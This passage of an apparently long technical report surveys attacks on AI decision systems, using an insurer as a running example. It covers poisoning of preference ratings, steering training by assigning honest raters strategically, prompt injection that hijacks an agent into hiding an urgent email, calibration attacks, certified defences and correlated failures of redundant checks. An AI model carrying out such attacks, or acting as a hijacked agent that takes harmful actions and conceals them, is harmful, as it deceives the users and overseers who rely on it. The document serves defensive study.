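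This seems to conflict with an earlier theoretical result, which Yang and colleagues cite, that an attacker who adds comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the dataset. But that result concerns forcing a model's whole behaviour close to a chosen target, while Hillel and colleagues changed a model's answers on one narrow subject. An insurer that trains a model on customers' ratings should probably worry more about the narrow attack, since a fraudster needs to change the model's behaviour on only one kind of claim.

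The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. The model produced insecure code in 60% of solutions, but with datasets of up to 5,000 ratings it went back to its usual answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, only 16% of its written answers were false. Most of the results come from one training method and a 7-billion-parameter model. With DPO, the paper reports a rate of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on written answers.

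Some developers give ratings less influence than this experiment assumes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot in commercial use, found that models trained to predict users' ratings were unsuitable as a direct training goal. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, but not for useful clarifying questions. To avoid this bias, the developers used the predicted ratings only as an extra score for ranking possible answers, which probably also makes poisoning harder.

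### Steering a model with honest ratings

An attacker may be able to change what a model learns without falsifying any ratings. Suppose the insurer trains a model on the judgments of two examiners. Anna is strict about theft claims and lenient about injury claims, and Ben is the opposite. A contractor schedules their work. If the contractor gives Anna the theft claims and Ben the injury claims, the model learns to be strict about both. If the contractor switches them, it learns to be lenient about both. Either way, each examiner answers honestly and judges the same number of claims.

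*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) tested this with existing judgments of whether a chatbot's replies were safe. In each test, 104 people judged three replies each, and the scheduler used their past judgments to decide who judged which replies. The schedule kept everyone's workload, the number of judgments per reply and the gender balance the same. In one split of the data, the share of new replies that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 15.6% to 72.4%. In another it rose only from 0% to 5.0%, so the effect depends heavily on the people and replies involved.

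The researchers also used 48 people's ratings of how hazardous traffic videos looked. Models trained under schedules designed to raise or lower the scores differed by 7.0 points on a 100-point scale. Using a rule that ignored past judgments to set half of the assignments reduced the difference to 2.8 points, with no loss of ratings. Requiring each person to rate a set number of videos from each group of similar videos helped less, and it showed no clear benefit on the chatbot replies.

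The insurer could therefore assign at least half of its training claims by lottery and record who scheduled the rest. Some claims would then go to examiners who know less about them.

### Replacing an agent's goal

An AI agent receives its goal as text and also reads emails, web pages and documents written by other people, so an attacker can replace the goal by putting instructions in that material, which is called prompt injection. OWASP (2025), a community project that publishes lists of software security risks, released its first list for AI agents in December 2025, and the first risk on it is "Agent Goal Hijack". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, an online summary, defines this as using malicious inputs to manipulate an agent's objectives so that it departs from the intended objective.

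For example, an office worker asks an agent to find urgent emails. Hidden instructions in a marketing email cause the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The worker sees a normal-looking list and misses the deadline.

This scenario comes from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 AI models in 41 scenarios. For an attack to succeed in most scenarios, the agent had to take a particular harmful action and show no sign of it in its final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

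A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection if an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5%, ten attempts would give a 59% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, but participants' success rate stayed roughly constant throughout the competition, so they weren't running out of attacks that worked.

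Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. A real attacker would usually have to guess. On the other hand, the averages include many attempts by beginners, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate share of the successes. The models date from 2025, and most ran without the step-by-step reasoning that many businesses now use, so attack success rates may be quite different for newer agents.

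How the text reaches the agent also matters. *LivePI* (2026) found that attacks sent by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. It also found that an attack with the same goal can work much better through a channel that the agent treats as a source of instructions. An insurer should therefore keep claimants' messages out of the chat channel its staff use to direct an agent.

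Telling the model to treat outside text as data also helps, as Yao and colleagues found with news articles. But this works only if the model follows the instruction, and Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence have repeatedly got past methods that once seemed to stop every attack.

Limits on what an agent can do don't depend on the agent following its instructions. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a guide from a security company, describes OWASP's principle of "least agency", giving an agent only the autonomy its task requires. For example, an agent that summarises emails doesn't need permission to mark them as read. Without that permission, it could still leave a contract deadline out of its summary, but the email would stay unread in the recipient's inbox.

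A typed decision model is an extreme case of this restriction. A claimant's text can push it towards a wrong answer but can't give it a new task, such as sending an email.

### Protecting the data behind the objective

A cap on each user's influence makes it harder for one person to poison an objective. If 100 ratings are enough to change a model's answers and the insurer counts at most five per customer, the attacker needs 20 accounts. Like a limit on attempts, a cap helps only if extra accounts are hard to open. It also reduces the influence of honest customers who send many useful ratings. A cap can't stop a dishonest scheduler, since everyone in the gerrymandering experiments already had the same workload.

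Robust averaging limits the effect of extreme values, but it works poorly on the insurer's costs. Blocking an honest customer's claim usually costs the insurer nothing, but in a few cases it costs 200. The median cost is therefore zero, with or without an attack. Suppose the insurer discards the 36 highest costs instead. If the 36 fraudsters have complained, the estimate returns to 10. If they haven't, the insurer discards all five real losses, estimates the cost at zero, and sets its threshold at zero, so the software blocks every claim.

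Trimming preference data involves a similar trade-off. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai removed the comparisons that could do the most damage if someone had swapped their labels. They didn't need to know which labels were false, because a comparison's possible damage is the same whichever way it is labelled.

A test of trimming used 160,000 comparisons with 48,000 labels swapped, and measured how far the resulting model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker had swapped the most damaging labels, trimming cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attacker who chose labels to reach a specific goal, trimming cut the distance by only 9.3% compared with the same training without trimming. The defender also has to guess how many labels the attacker swapped. When the attack is small,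 discarding good comparisons can do more harm than the attack.

Checking the facts works better than any formula for the insurer's complaints. If the insurer investigated 10 of the 41 cancellations at random, it would expect to find about nine fraudsters. At 50 per investigation, this would cost 500, a third of what the false complaints cost it each day.

The insurer could keep its old estimate until the investigators finish, but a long delay is risky if the complaints are real. If the cost of blocking an honest claim had risen to 60, blocking the 100 claims between 0.10 and 0.40 would cost 4,500 a day, while paying them would cost 2,250. The insurer would lose 2,250 a day by ignoring real complaints, more than the 1,500 a day it would lose by believing false ones.

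## Can calibration be made to hold under attack?

Some defences can limit how much small numerical changes to an input, such as slightly altered pixels in a photograph, distort a model's confidence. Text is harder to protect because an attacker can add whole sentences, and the strongest guarantees tested on short texts cover only a few extra words. Ordinary recalibration gives almost no protection against either kind of attack.

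### Why recalibration doesn't help

A common way to recalibrate a model is temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's raw scores by the same number, T, before converting them into probabilities. The developer picks the T that best matches confidence to accuracy on old cases. With two possible answers, dividing by T raises the odds to the power 1/T. If T is 2, a confidence of 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1) drops to 0.81 (odds of √19, or about 4.4, to 1).

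Temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a constant T, works well when the model is overconfident by a similar amount on most cases. But a calibration attack can lower confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones. Suppose an attacker has lowered the confidence in a right answer to 0.60 and raised the confidence in a wrong one to 0.98. With T = 2, these become 0.55 and 0.88. The wrong answer still has the higher confidence, and would with any other T, because the same T applies to every case while the attacker's changes differ between cases.

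Obadinma and colleagues compared defences against their maximum miscalibration attack, which raises some confidence scores and lowers others. The table gives results for the ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Splines, which fit a flexible curve instead of one number | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 |
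| Training on ordinary attacks | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| AAA, which alters the model's outputs to mislead attackers | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

The two recalibration methods had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) before the attack and the highest after it, so an insurer that chose its defence by testing on clean claims would have picked one of them.

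Compression scaling, which the researchers designed for these attacks, had the lowest ECE after the attack. It assumes that a good classifier is usually right and usually confident, so most of the damage comes from attacks that lower confidence. It therefore moves low confidences into a narrower, higher range.

However, a lower ECE doesn't mean that a confidence gate works again. Suppose a model gets 88 of 100 answers right, and an attack leaves the right answers at a confidence of 0.45 and the wrong ones at 0.95. The ECE is then 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.95 = 0.60. If compression raises 0.45 to 0.85 and 0.95 to 0.98, the ECE falls to 0.88 × 0.15 + 0.12 × 0.98 = 0.25, much as in the experiment. But both before and after compression, a gate with a cut-off of 0.9 would act on all 12 wrong answers and none of the right ones.

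### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training aims to make a model resist altered inputs by including them, with the right answers, in its training data. In the comparison above, it reduced the ECE after the attack from 0.606 to 0.431 but lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. Training on calibration attacks lowered accuracy less but also gave less protection. On photographs of traffic signs, ordinary adversarial training did much better, with an ECE of 0.160 after the attack and 96.2% accuracy.

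Obadinma and colleagues also tested three models from a public ranking of robust classifiers. The attack raised the models' ECE only to between 0.209 and 0.248, but their ECE was already between 0.137 and 0.190 without an attack, and their accuracy was only 62% to 69%.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, found a larger benefit from adversarial training on ImageNet. Their attack raised an ordinary model's calibration error from 3.70% to 47.23% without changing any of its predictions. The same attack raised an adversarially trained model's error from 9.03% to 11.62%, and the worst of the four attacks they tried at that strength raised it to 13.54%. The adversarially trained model was far better calibrated under attack, but its error without an attack was more than twice the ordinary model's.

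The 47.23% figure is for an attacker who knows the right answer to every question. An attacker who only lowered the model's confidence in whatever it predicted raised the error to 25.17%, still enough to ruin most thresholds. Emde and colleagues point out that an attacker may want the damage to be noticed. If a lender monitors calibration and withdraws a model when it looks abnormal, an attacker can shut the model down by spoiling its calibration.

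Adversarial training comes with no guarantee, since a stronger or different search may find changes that the training didn't cover. In the JevAdvBench experiments, calibration training without attacks didn't reduce the attack success rate.

### Certifying calibration

A certificate is a proof about every change up to a given size, including changes nobody has thought of yet. Emde and colleagues build one for calibration in three steps.

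The first step is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and averages the model's predictions. The experiments used 100,000 copies per image. If an attacker alters the image slightly, its noisy copies still look much like those of the original, so the average can't change much, whatever model is used.

The second step calculates how far the average can move. The size of an alteration is its radius, r: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the averaged confidence is p, the confidence after any change within the radius is at least

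Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into the share of a bell curve that lies below it. Replacing the minus sign with a plus gives the upper limit. For a confidence of 0.95, noise of 0.5 and a radius of 0.25, the limits are 0.87 and 0.98. The same kind of reasoning shows for which images the predicted answer can't change either.

The third step finds the worst calibration over a whole set of cases. This is easy for the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong). The certificate guarantees that an attacker can't change the answers, so the worst they can do is push the confidence in each right answer to its lower limit and in each wrong answer to its upper limit.

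| Answer | Confidence | Worst confidence within the radius | Squared error | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| Right | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.0025 | 0.0400 |
| Right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.3600 | 0.8100 |
| Average | | | 0.103 | 0.275 |

No attack within the radius can raise the Brier score above 0.275, but a gate can still perform badly within that bound. With a cut-off of 0.8, the software acts on the three right answers before the attack. In the worst case, it acts on one right answer and the wrong one, so selective risk rises from zero to 50%.

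The expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to bound than the Brier score because it groups predictions by confidence, and an attacker can move a prediction into another group. Suppose the attacker can give a right answer any confidence from 0.72 to 0.90, and a wrong one any from 0.60 to 0.78. Pushing them to 0.72 and 0.78 gives the worst Brier score. But both then fall in the group from 0.7 to 0.8, where the average confidence is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is only 0.25. If the attacker leaves the wrong answer at 0.69, it falls in a different group. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are then 0.28 and 0.69, and the ECE is 0.485.

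Emde and colleagues therefore search over confidences and groups together by solving a mixed-integer program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers). Their method finds worse cases than two simpler searches, but it can miss the worst one. It therefore gives an estimate of the worst ECE, whereas the limit on the Brier score is proven.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the radius. The last column gives the better result from two kinds of extra training on calibration attacks.

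| Radius | Certified accuracy | Estimated worst ECE, adversarial training | Estimated worst ECE, with training on calibration attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% to 86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74% to 78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56% to 59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35% to 38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

These radii are small. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, so a radius of 0.5 spread evenly changes each value by 0.5 / √3,072, or about 0.009. That is roughly two steps on the 0-to-255 scale, which few people would notice. Yet the estimated worst ECE at this radius is 41%, even though the estimate covers only images whose predictions the researchers could certify. An insurer that must tell a fraud probability of 0.05 from one of 0.15 couldn't set a threshold with an error that large. The extra training on calibration attacks helped at the larger radii on CIFAR-10, but improved results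 on ImageNet by only 1% to 2%.

### Certifying one confidence group at a time

A gate with a cut-off of 0.9 depends mostly on answers near or above 0.9, so its owner needs to know how wrong those confidences can be, whatever the average is. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, calculate a separate limit for each confidence group. Their method works on an existing model without retraining it. For each group, the limit is the sum of three parts:

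gap on clean data + allowance for sampling error + largest change in confidence.

Suppose a group holds 200 images, and its average confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.03 on clean data. The sampling allowance is √(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 200)), or about 0.10. If a change of one unit in the image can move the confidence by at most 1, a radius of 0.1 adds 0.10, which brings the total limit to 0.23. With only 20 images in the group, the sampling allowance alone would be 0.30.

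Fillioux and colleagues tested this in 220 settings, covering 11 medical image tasks, four models and five kinds of alteration. On the eight tasks where the test images resembled the earlier ones, and with vision transformers, the measured gap stayed within the limit for 90% to 99% of groups. Two simpler methods kept fewer than half of the groups within the limit. Results were much worse on the other three tasks, where the test images differed from the earlier ones. With a ResNet, only 23% to 57% of groups stayed within the limit.

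The limits were also loose. On the two smaller vision transformers, they differed from the measured gap by an average of 0.32 to 0.50, so a hospital might learn only that answers given at 90% confidence are right at least half the time.

CalCErt also isn't a strict proof. It estimates how much an alteration can change the confidence from the slope of the confidence at the original image, but the slope may be steeper a short distance away. The sampling allowance doesn't cover correct answers that an attack makes wrong. The researchers describe the work as an exploratory first step.

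### Conformal prediction on altered inputs

Conformal prediction avoids some of these problems because it works even when the model's confidence is inaccurate. It produces a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, but the guarantee fails when attackers alter new cases. Robust conformal prediction restores it for any alteration up to a given size, provided that the cases used for calibration are clean.

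*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) traces the approach to 2022, when Gendler and colleagues combined conformal prediction with randomised smoothing. The usual method calculates how far an alteration could move an answer's score, then loosens the threshold by that amount. In the earlier insurance example, a minimum probability of 0.30 put two of the four departments in the set. If an attacker could change any probability by up to 0.25, the insurer would have to lower the minimum to 0.05, and the set would also include the third department, which had a probability of 0.07.

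Early methods also needed many noisy copies of each input. With fewer copies, the average is less certain, so the method has to widen the sets. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that the best previous method produced much larger sets with fewer than 2,000 copies. For large radii or high guarantees, it returned every possible answer. The paper's method records only whether each copy's score passes a cut-off, which is easier to estimate than an average score, and gives small sets with about 150 copies.

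*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) adds noise only once to each old case and once to the new one. The method then aims for a higher guarantee than needed, using the smoothing formula to calculate how much higher. Suppose the insurer chooses departments from photographs, wants a 90% guarantee under attack, uses noise of 0.5 and has 99 old claims.

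| Radius | Guarantee to aim for without an attack | Position of the threshold among 99 old scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90th |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 97th |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 99th |
| 1.00 | 99.95% | Above all of them |

At a radius of 0.25, the threshold depends on the three strangest old claims, and at 0.50 on the single strangest. At 1.00, no old score is high enough to serve as the threshold, so every set contains all four departments and every claim goes to a reviewer. The insurer would need about 1,900 old claims to avoid this. The guarantee holds at all these radii, but the larger ones require more human review.

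The researchers found that their sets were about as small as those of the previous method with 70 to 110 copies. But the guarantee holds only on average over the random noise. An attacker who could predict the noise could break the guarantee, so the insurer would have to generate fresh noise for each claim.

### Raising false alarms in fraud detection

Banks can also use conformal methods to decide which transactions look unusual. The bank compares a new transaction's score with those of, say, 999 normal past transactions. If four of those look more unusual, the new transaction gets a value of (4 + 1) / 1,000 = 0.005. A standard procedure then chooses which transactions to flag, so that on average no more than a set share of those flagged, such as 10%, are normal. Statisticians call the average share of flagged transactions that are normal the false discovery rate.

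Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection*, studied an attacker who alters normal cases so that the detector flags them. They first assumed the attacker knows everything about the detector and the data, to find the worst-case damage. In their experiments, an attacker who saw only which cases the detector flagged did almost as much damage as one with full knowledge.

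The attack raised the false discovery rate significantly, while the detector still caught most of the truly abnormal cases. Suppose a bank flags 100 transactions, of which 90 are frauds. If an attacker gets another 60 normal transactions flagged, 70 of the 160 are now false alarms, or 44% instead of 10%. All 90 frauds are still flagged, so a bank that measured only the frauds it missed would see no change, but its investigators would have 60% more transactions to review.

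This attack doesn't hide any frauds, so it is more useful to a saboteur than to a thief. The saboteur has to control some normal transactions. They could make real payments that look suspicious, using their own accounts, though each account would probably soon attract attention.

### Guarantees that cover inserted text

The certificates so far assume a limit on the total size of many small numerical changes. That makes sense for pixels but not for words, since you can't add 0.01 to a sentence. Most successful attacks on typed decision models also added new text and left the original unchanged.

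A different kind of smoothing can protect against inserted words. *CERT-ED* (2024) makes many copies of a text, deletes tokens at random from each, and gives the answer the model chooses most often. If an attacker has inserted only a few tokens, many of the copies will have lost all of them, and those copies could also have been made from the original text.

Suppose the software deletes each token with probability d, and the model gives the right answer on a share μ of the copies of the original text. If an attacker inserts k tokens, the chance that a copy loses all of them is dᵏ. The right answer therefore keeps a share of at least

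dᵏ × μ,

and it still wins if this is above one half. With d = 0.9 and μ = 0.98, the share is at least 0.88 after one inserted token, 0.58 after five and 0.52 after six. After seven it could fall to 0.47, so the guarantee covers six tokens wherever the attacker puts them and whatever they are.

An attacker who adds a 20-token sentence is well beyond that limit. To cover 20 tokens, the insurer would have to delete about 97% of the text, leaving about seven of the 200 tokens in a typical claim. A model might still recognise a news story about football from seven random words, but it could hardly tell whether an accident happened as described.

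*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of tokens from longer texts, because they can lose more and still be recognisable. On reviews, spam and unreliable news, this let the guarantee cover more than 50% more token changes on average, with accuracy at most two percentage points lower. The changes can be insertions, deletions or replacements. The researchers acknowledge that counting edits is only a stand-in for measuring a change in meaning. For example, inserting "not" can reverse a statement that a long paraphrase would preserve.

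*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports the newest results, from sorting short news texts into four topics. The table shows the share of texts for which each method could certify the answer.

| Inserted tokens covered | Full certificate | Cheaper substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
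| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

With five inserted tokens, an insurer that automatically acted only on certified answers would send more than 85% of such texts to a reviewer.

The substitute method reduces the computation needed for smoothing, which often takes about 2,000 runs of the model per case. It runs the full certificate only on a few hundred clean old cases and uses the results to set a cut-off for a simple check, which approves a new case if the model is confident enough on a single noisy copy. On ImageNet, this reduced the runs per image from 2,000 to 51, most of which were used to choose the answer. The share of certified images fell from 70.1% to 56.1% at a radius of 0.14. Running the full certificate only on images that failed the simple check raised the share to 72.4%, but needed 829 runs per image on average.

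The check that uses fewer resources guarantees only that, on average, no more than 5% of future cases both get a changed answer and pass the check. This is a serious weakness against fraud. With 10,000 claims a day, the insurer's 5% limit allows an average of 500 mistakes a day, so if 200 of those claims are false, an attacker could get all 200 past the check without breaking the guarantee.

Cost may matter less for typed decision models. *AdaptDel* uses 5,000 copies of each text. At Jev's price of 4.2 cents per million tokens, 5,000 full copies of a 200-token claim would cost about 4 cents, not counting the question. The bigger obstacle is that these methods work best with models trained on texts with missing words, and an insurer may be unable to train a closed service this way.

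*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyses SmoothLLM, a defence against text that an attacker adds to the end of a prompt. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and compares the results. The paper's guarantee assumes that changing a certain number of characters in the added text will nearly always stop the attack. That is plausible for the strings of odd symbols that some automated searches produce. But an argument can still persuade with a few spelling mistakes in it, so the guarantee may not apply to the flawed arguments that worked so well on Jev.

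### When there is no honest original

All the certificates for altered inputs compare the altered case with an unaltered one, and guarantee either that the answer won't change or that the prediction set will still contain the right answer. This makes sense when a fraudster adds a note to someone else's invoice. But a person who invents an insurance claim writes the whole description, so there is no honest version to compare it with. If the model accepts the invented claim, a certificate can only confirm that it would still accept the claim after a few small edits.

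An insurer can get a stronger guarantee by giving the model less input. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* proposes this for detecting attacks on computer networks. It calculates the score from a version of the data that is unaffected by the changes an attacker can make, whereas most robust conformal methods keep the score as it is and limit how far an attacker can move it.

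The insurer could do something similar by scoring claims only on its own policy records and on prices it has checked with the garage. Nothing a claimant wrote could then change the score. But the model would also ignore honest claimants' accounts of the accident, so it would probably send more claims to reviewers. The guarantee would also still assume that new claims resemble the old ones, and fraudsters can break that assumption just by submitting more false claims.

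## When do redundant checks help?

A second check helps only if it catches attacks that get past the first. Suppose an insurer pays a claim only when two checks both approve it, and an attack fools each check 30% of the time. If the checks fail independently, the attack fools both in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. But if the second check fails in 80% of the cases where the first one does, the attack fools both in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of cases.

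Two checks also block more honest claims than one. If each wrongly blocks 5% of honest claims and the errors are independent, the pair blocks 9.75%. If four fifths of each check's errors coincide with the other's, the pair blocks 6%. A second check that closely resembles the first therefore blocks few additional honest claims, but it also adds little protection.

### How much the overlap matters

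Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two checks fail together. If the checks have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of cases that fool both is

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The correlation ρ between two checks' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each check fails 30% of the time, the joint failure rate is 0.09 + 0.21ρ, so a joint rate of 24% means a correlation of about 0.71. The joint rate cannot exceed the error rate of the better check.

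People often advise using models from different families, such as one from Meta and one from Alibaba. Gorbett and colleagues tested this advice by having 15 open models judge whether simple claims were true, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' activity, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models matters a great deal, but family is a poor guide to which models to pair.

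Under the formula, making a check more accurate can reduce joint failures more than making its errors less correlated with the other check's. If two checks each fail 30% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both fail in 16.6% of cases. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 14.5%. Keeping the original correlation but replacing the second check with one that fails 20% of the time lowers it to 12.6%.

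These were ordinary mistakes, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that fool both checks. Edits that fool one model often fool others, so an insurer that measured how often both checks fail on ordinary claims would probably underestimate how often both fail under attack.

Measuring the overlap normally requires cases with known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared mistakes without them. The insurer could ask each model separately whether a repair cost more than a certain amount, and whether it cost that amount or less. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and if both models do this, they share a mistake. The method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. It misses a shared mistake when either model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because that model's answers are consistent.

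### Why models make the same mistakes

Models trained on similar text with similar methods can easily learn the same misleading patterns. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger for models that came from the same company, shared a basic design or were similar in size.

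The correlation was also larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so the insurer may increase it by replacing a check with a more accurate one. Supplier names also don't reliably show which models will make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

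Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. However many similar models Kohli added, the total could never exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

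All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, because the answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people chose, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds the same pattern with legal questions. When its 15 models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

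| Study | Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Does one sentence follow from another? | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli | The same, with other sentences | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli | Which explanation fits the events better? | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Legal questions | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because the best model is known only after the test. An insurer would have to choose a model in advance and might choose badly.

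Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems. This shared failure rate limits the accuracy of any system that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by passing hard cases along a chain, because no pick can be right when every model is wrong. For a gate that pays only when all its checks approve, the relevant measure is how often they all approve the same false claim.

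Using a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that ordinary language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors when grading against a rubric, so passing cases between them gained little. In the earlier test with pairs of AI-written answers, however, passing Jev's uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra raised accuracy. The benefit seems to depend on the task, so the insurer would have to measure it on its own claims.

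### Combining models against a confidence attack

Averaging two models' probabilities gives some protection against attacks on confidence. Obadinma and colleagues combined their two image classifiers, a ResNet and a vision transformer, and altered photographs to lower the transformer's confidence, without taking the ResNet into account. The combined model's average confidence still fell from 0.920 to 0.708 when the attacker could see only the transformer's probabilities, and to 0.637 when the attacker had full access to it.

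The transformer alone did much worse. Its average confidence fell from 0.882 to 0.404 under the weaker attack, so the second model prevented a good part of the damage. But even with both models the average was 0.708, which means at least a fifth of the answers must have a confidence below 0.9. A gate with that cut-off would send all of those to reviewers.

The stronger attack seems to have changed the combined model's answers too, although it was designed to leave the transformer's answers unchanged. Accuracy can't differ from average confidence by more than the ECE, which was 0.048 for the combined model after the attack. The combined model's accuracy must therefore have been below 0.69, compared with at least 0.89 before the attack. An attacker who targeted both models at once could probably do more damage.

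### Comparing a defence with a stricter model

A defence can look effective just because it blocks more of everything. Suppose a defence reduces the share of attacks on the insurer that succeed from 60% to 25%, but raises the share of honest claims the software refuses from 10% to 20%. The insurer could instead keep the original model and make its threshold stricter until it also refused 20% of honest claims. The defence is worth having only if more than 25% of attacks would still succeed at that stricter threshold.

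*One Word Opens the Gate* applies this test, called a matched baseline, to small open decision models that allow or block an AI agent's actions. The attacks added ordinary-looking text to the part of the input that outsiders write, or changed the name of an answer option. The paper compares four defences on three models and six security policies, for a total of 72 comparisons.

| Defence | Better than a stricter model | Tied | Worse |
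|---|---|---|---|
| Show the model only the fields that the policy mentions | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Average the answers under three sets of neutral option names | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Ask under two sets of option names and block if the answers differ | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Replace the option names with neutral ones | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 45 | 21 | 6 |

One model accounts for 19 of the 21 ties. Its input never includes the option names, so three of the defences couldn't change that input. On the other two models, the defences won 40 of 48 comparisons.

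The researchers then attacked each defence, knowing how it worked. One defence, showing the model only the relevant fields, had stopped every attack in the original test. When the attacker wrote in those fields instead, at least one policy failed completely on four of five models, and the worst policy on the fifth failed 55.7% of the time. The defence still worked on policies where the attacker had no wording from the permitted case to imitate.

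Asking the same question in two versions is the easiest redundant check to add, but it is weaker against attacks designed to fool both versions. On the three models that read option names, attacks designed for one version succeeded between 28% and 53% of the time on average, while attacks designed for both succeeded between 53% and 72% of the time.

These attackers chose from a fixed stock of text, so a more determined one could succeed more often. The models were small, with at most 421 million parameters, and the study didn't include Jev. Its success rates may not apply to larger commercial models, but the matched baseline is a useful test for those too.

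### When a reversed decision looks normal

The same researchers examined 1,410 decisions that their attacks had reversed, to see whether a confidence gate could have sent them to a second check. They measured how far the model's probability was from 0.5, the point where the decision changes. The distance averaged 0.149 before the attack and 0.151 afterwards, so the model was about as confident in the wrong decision as it had been in the right one, at about 65%.

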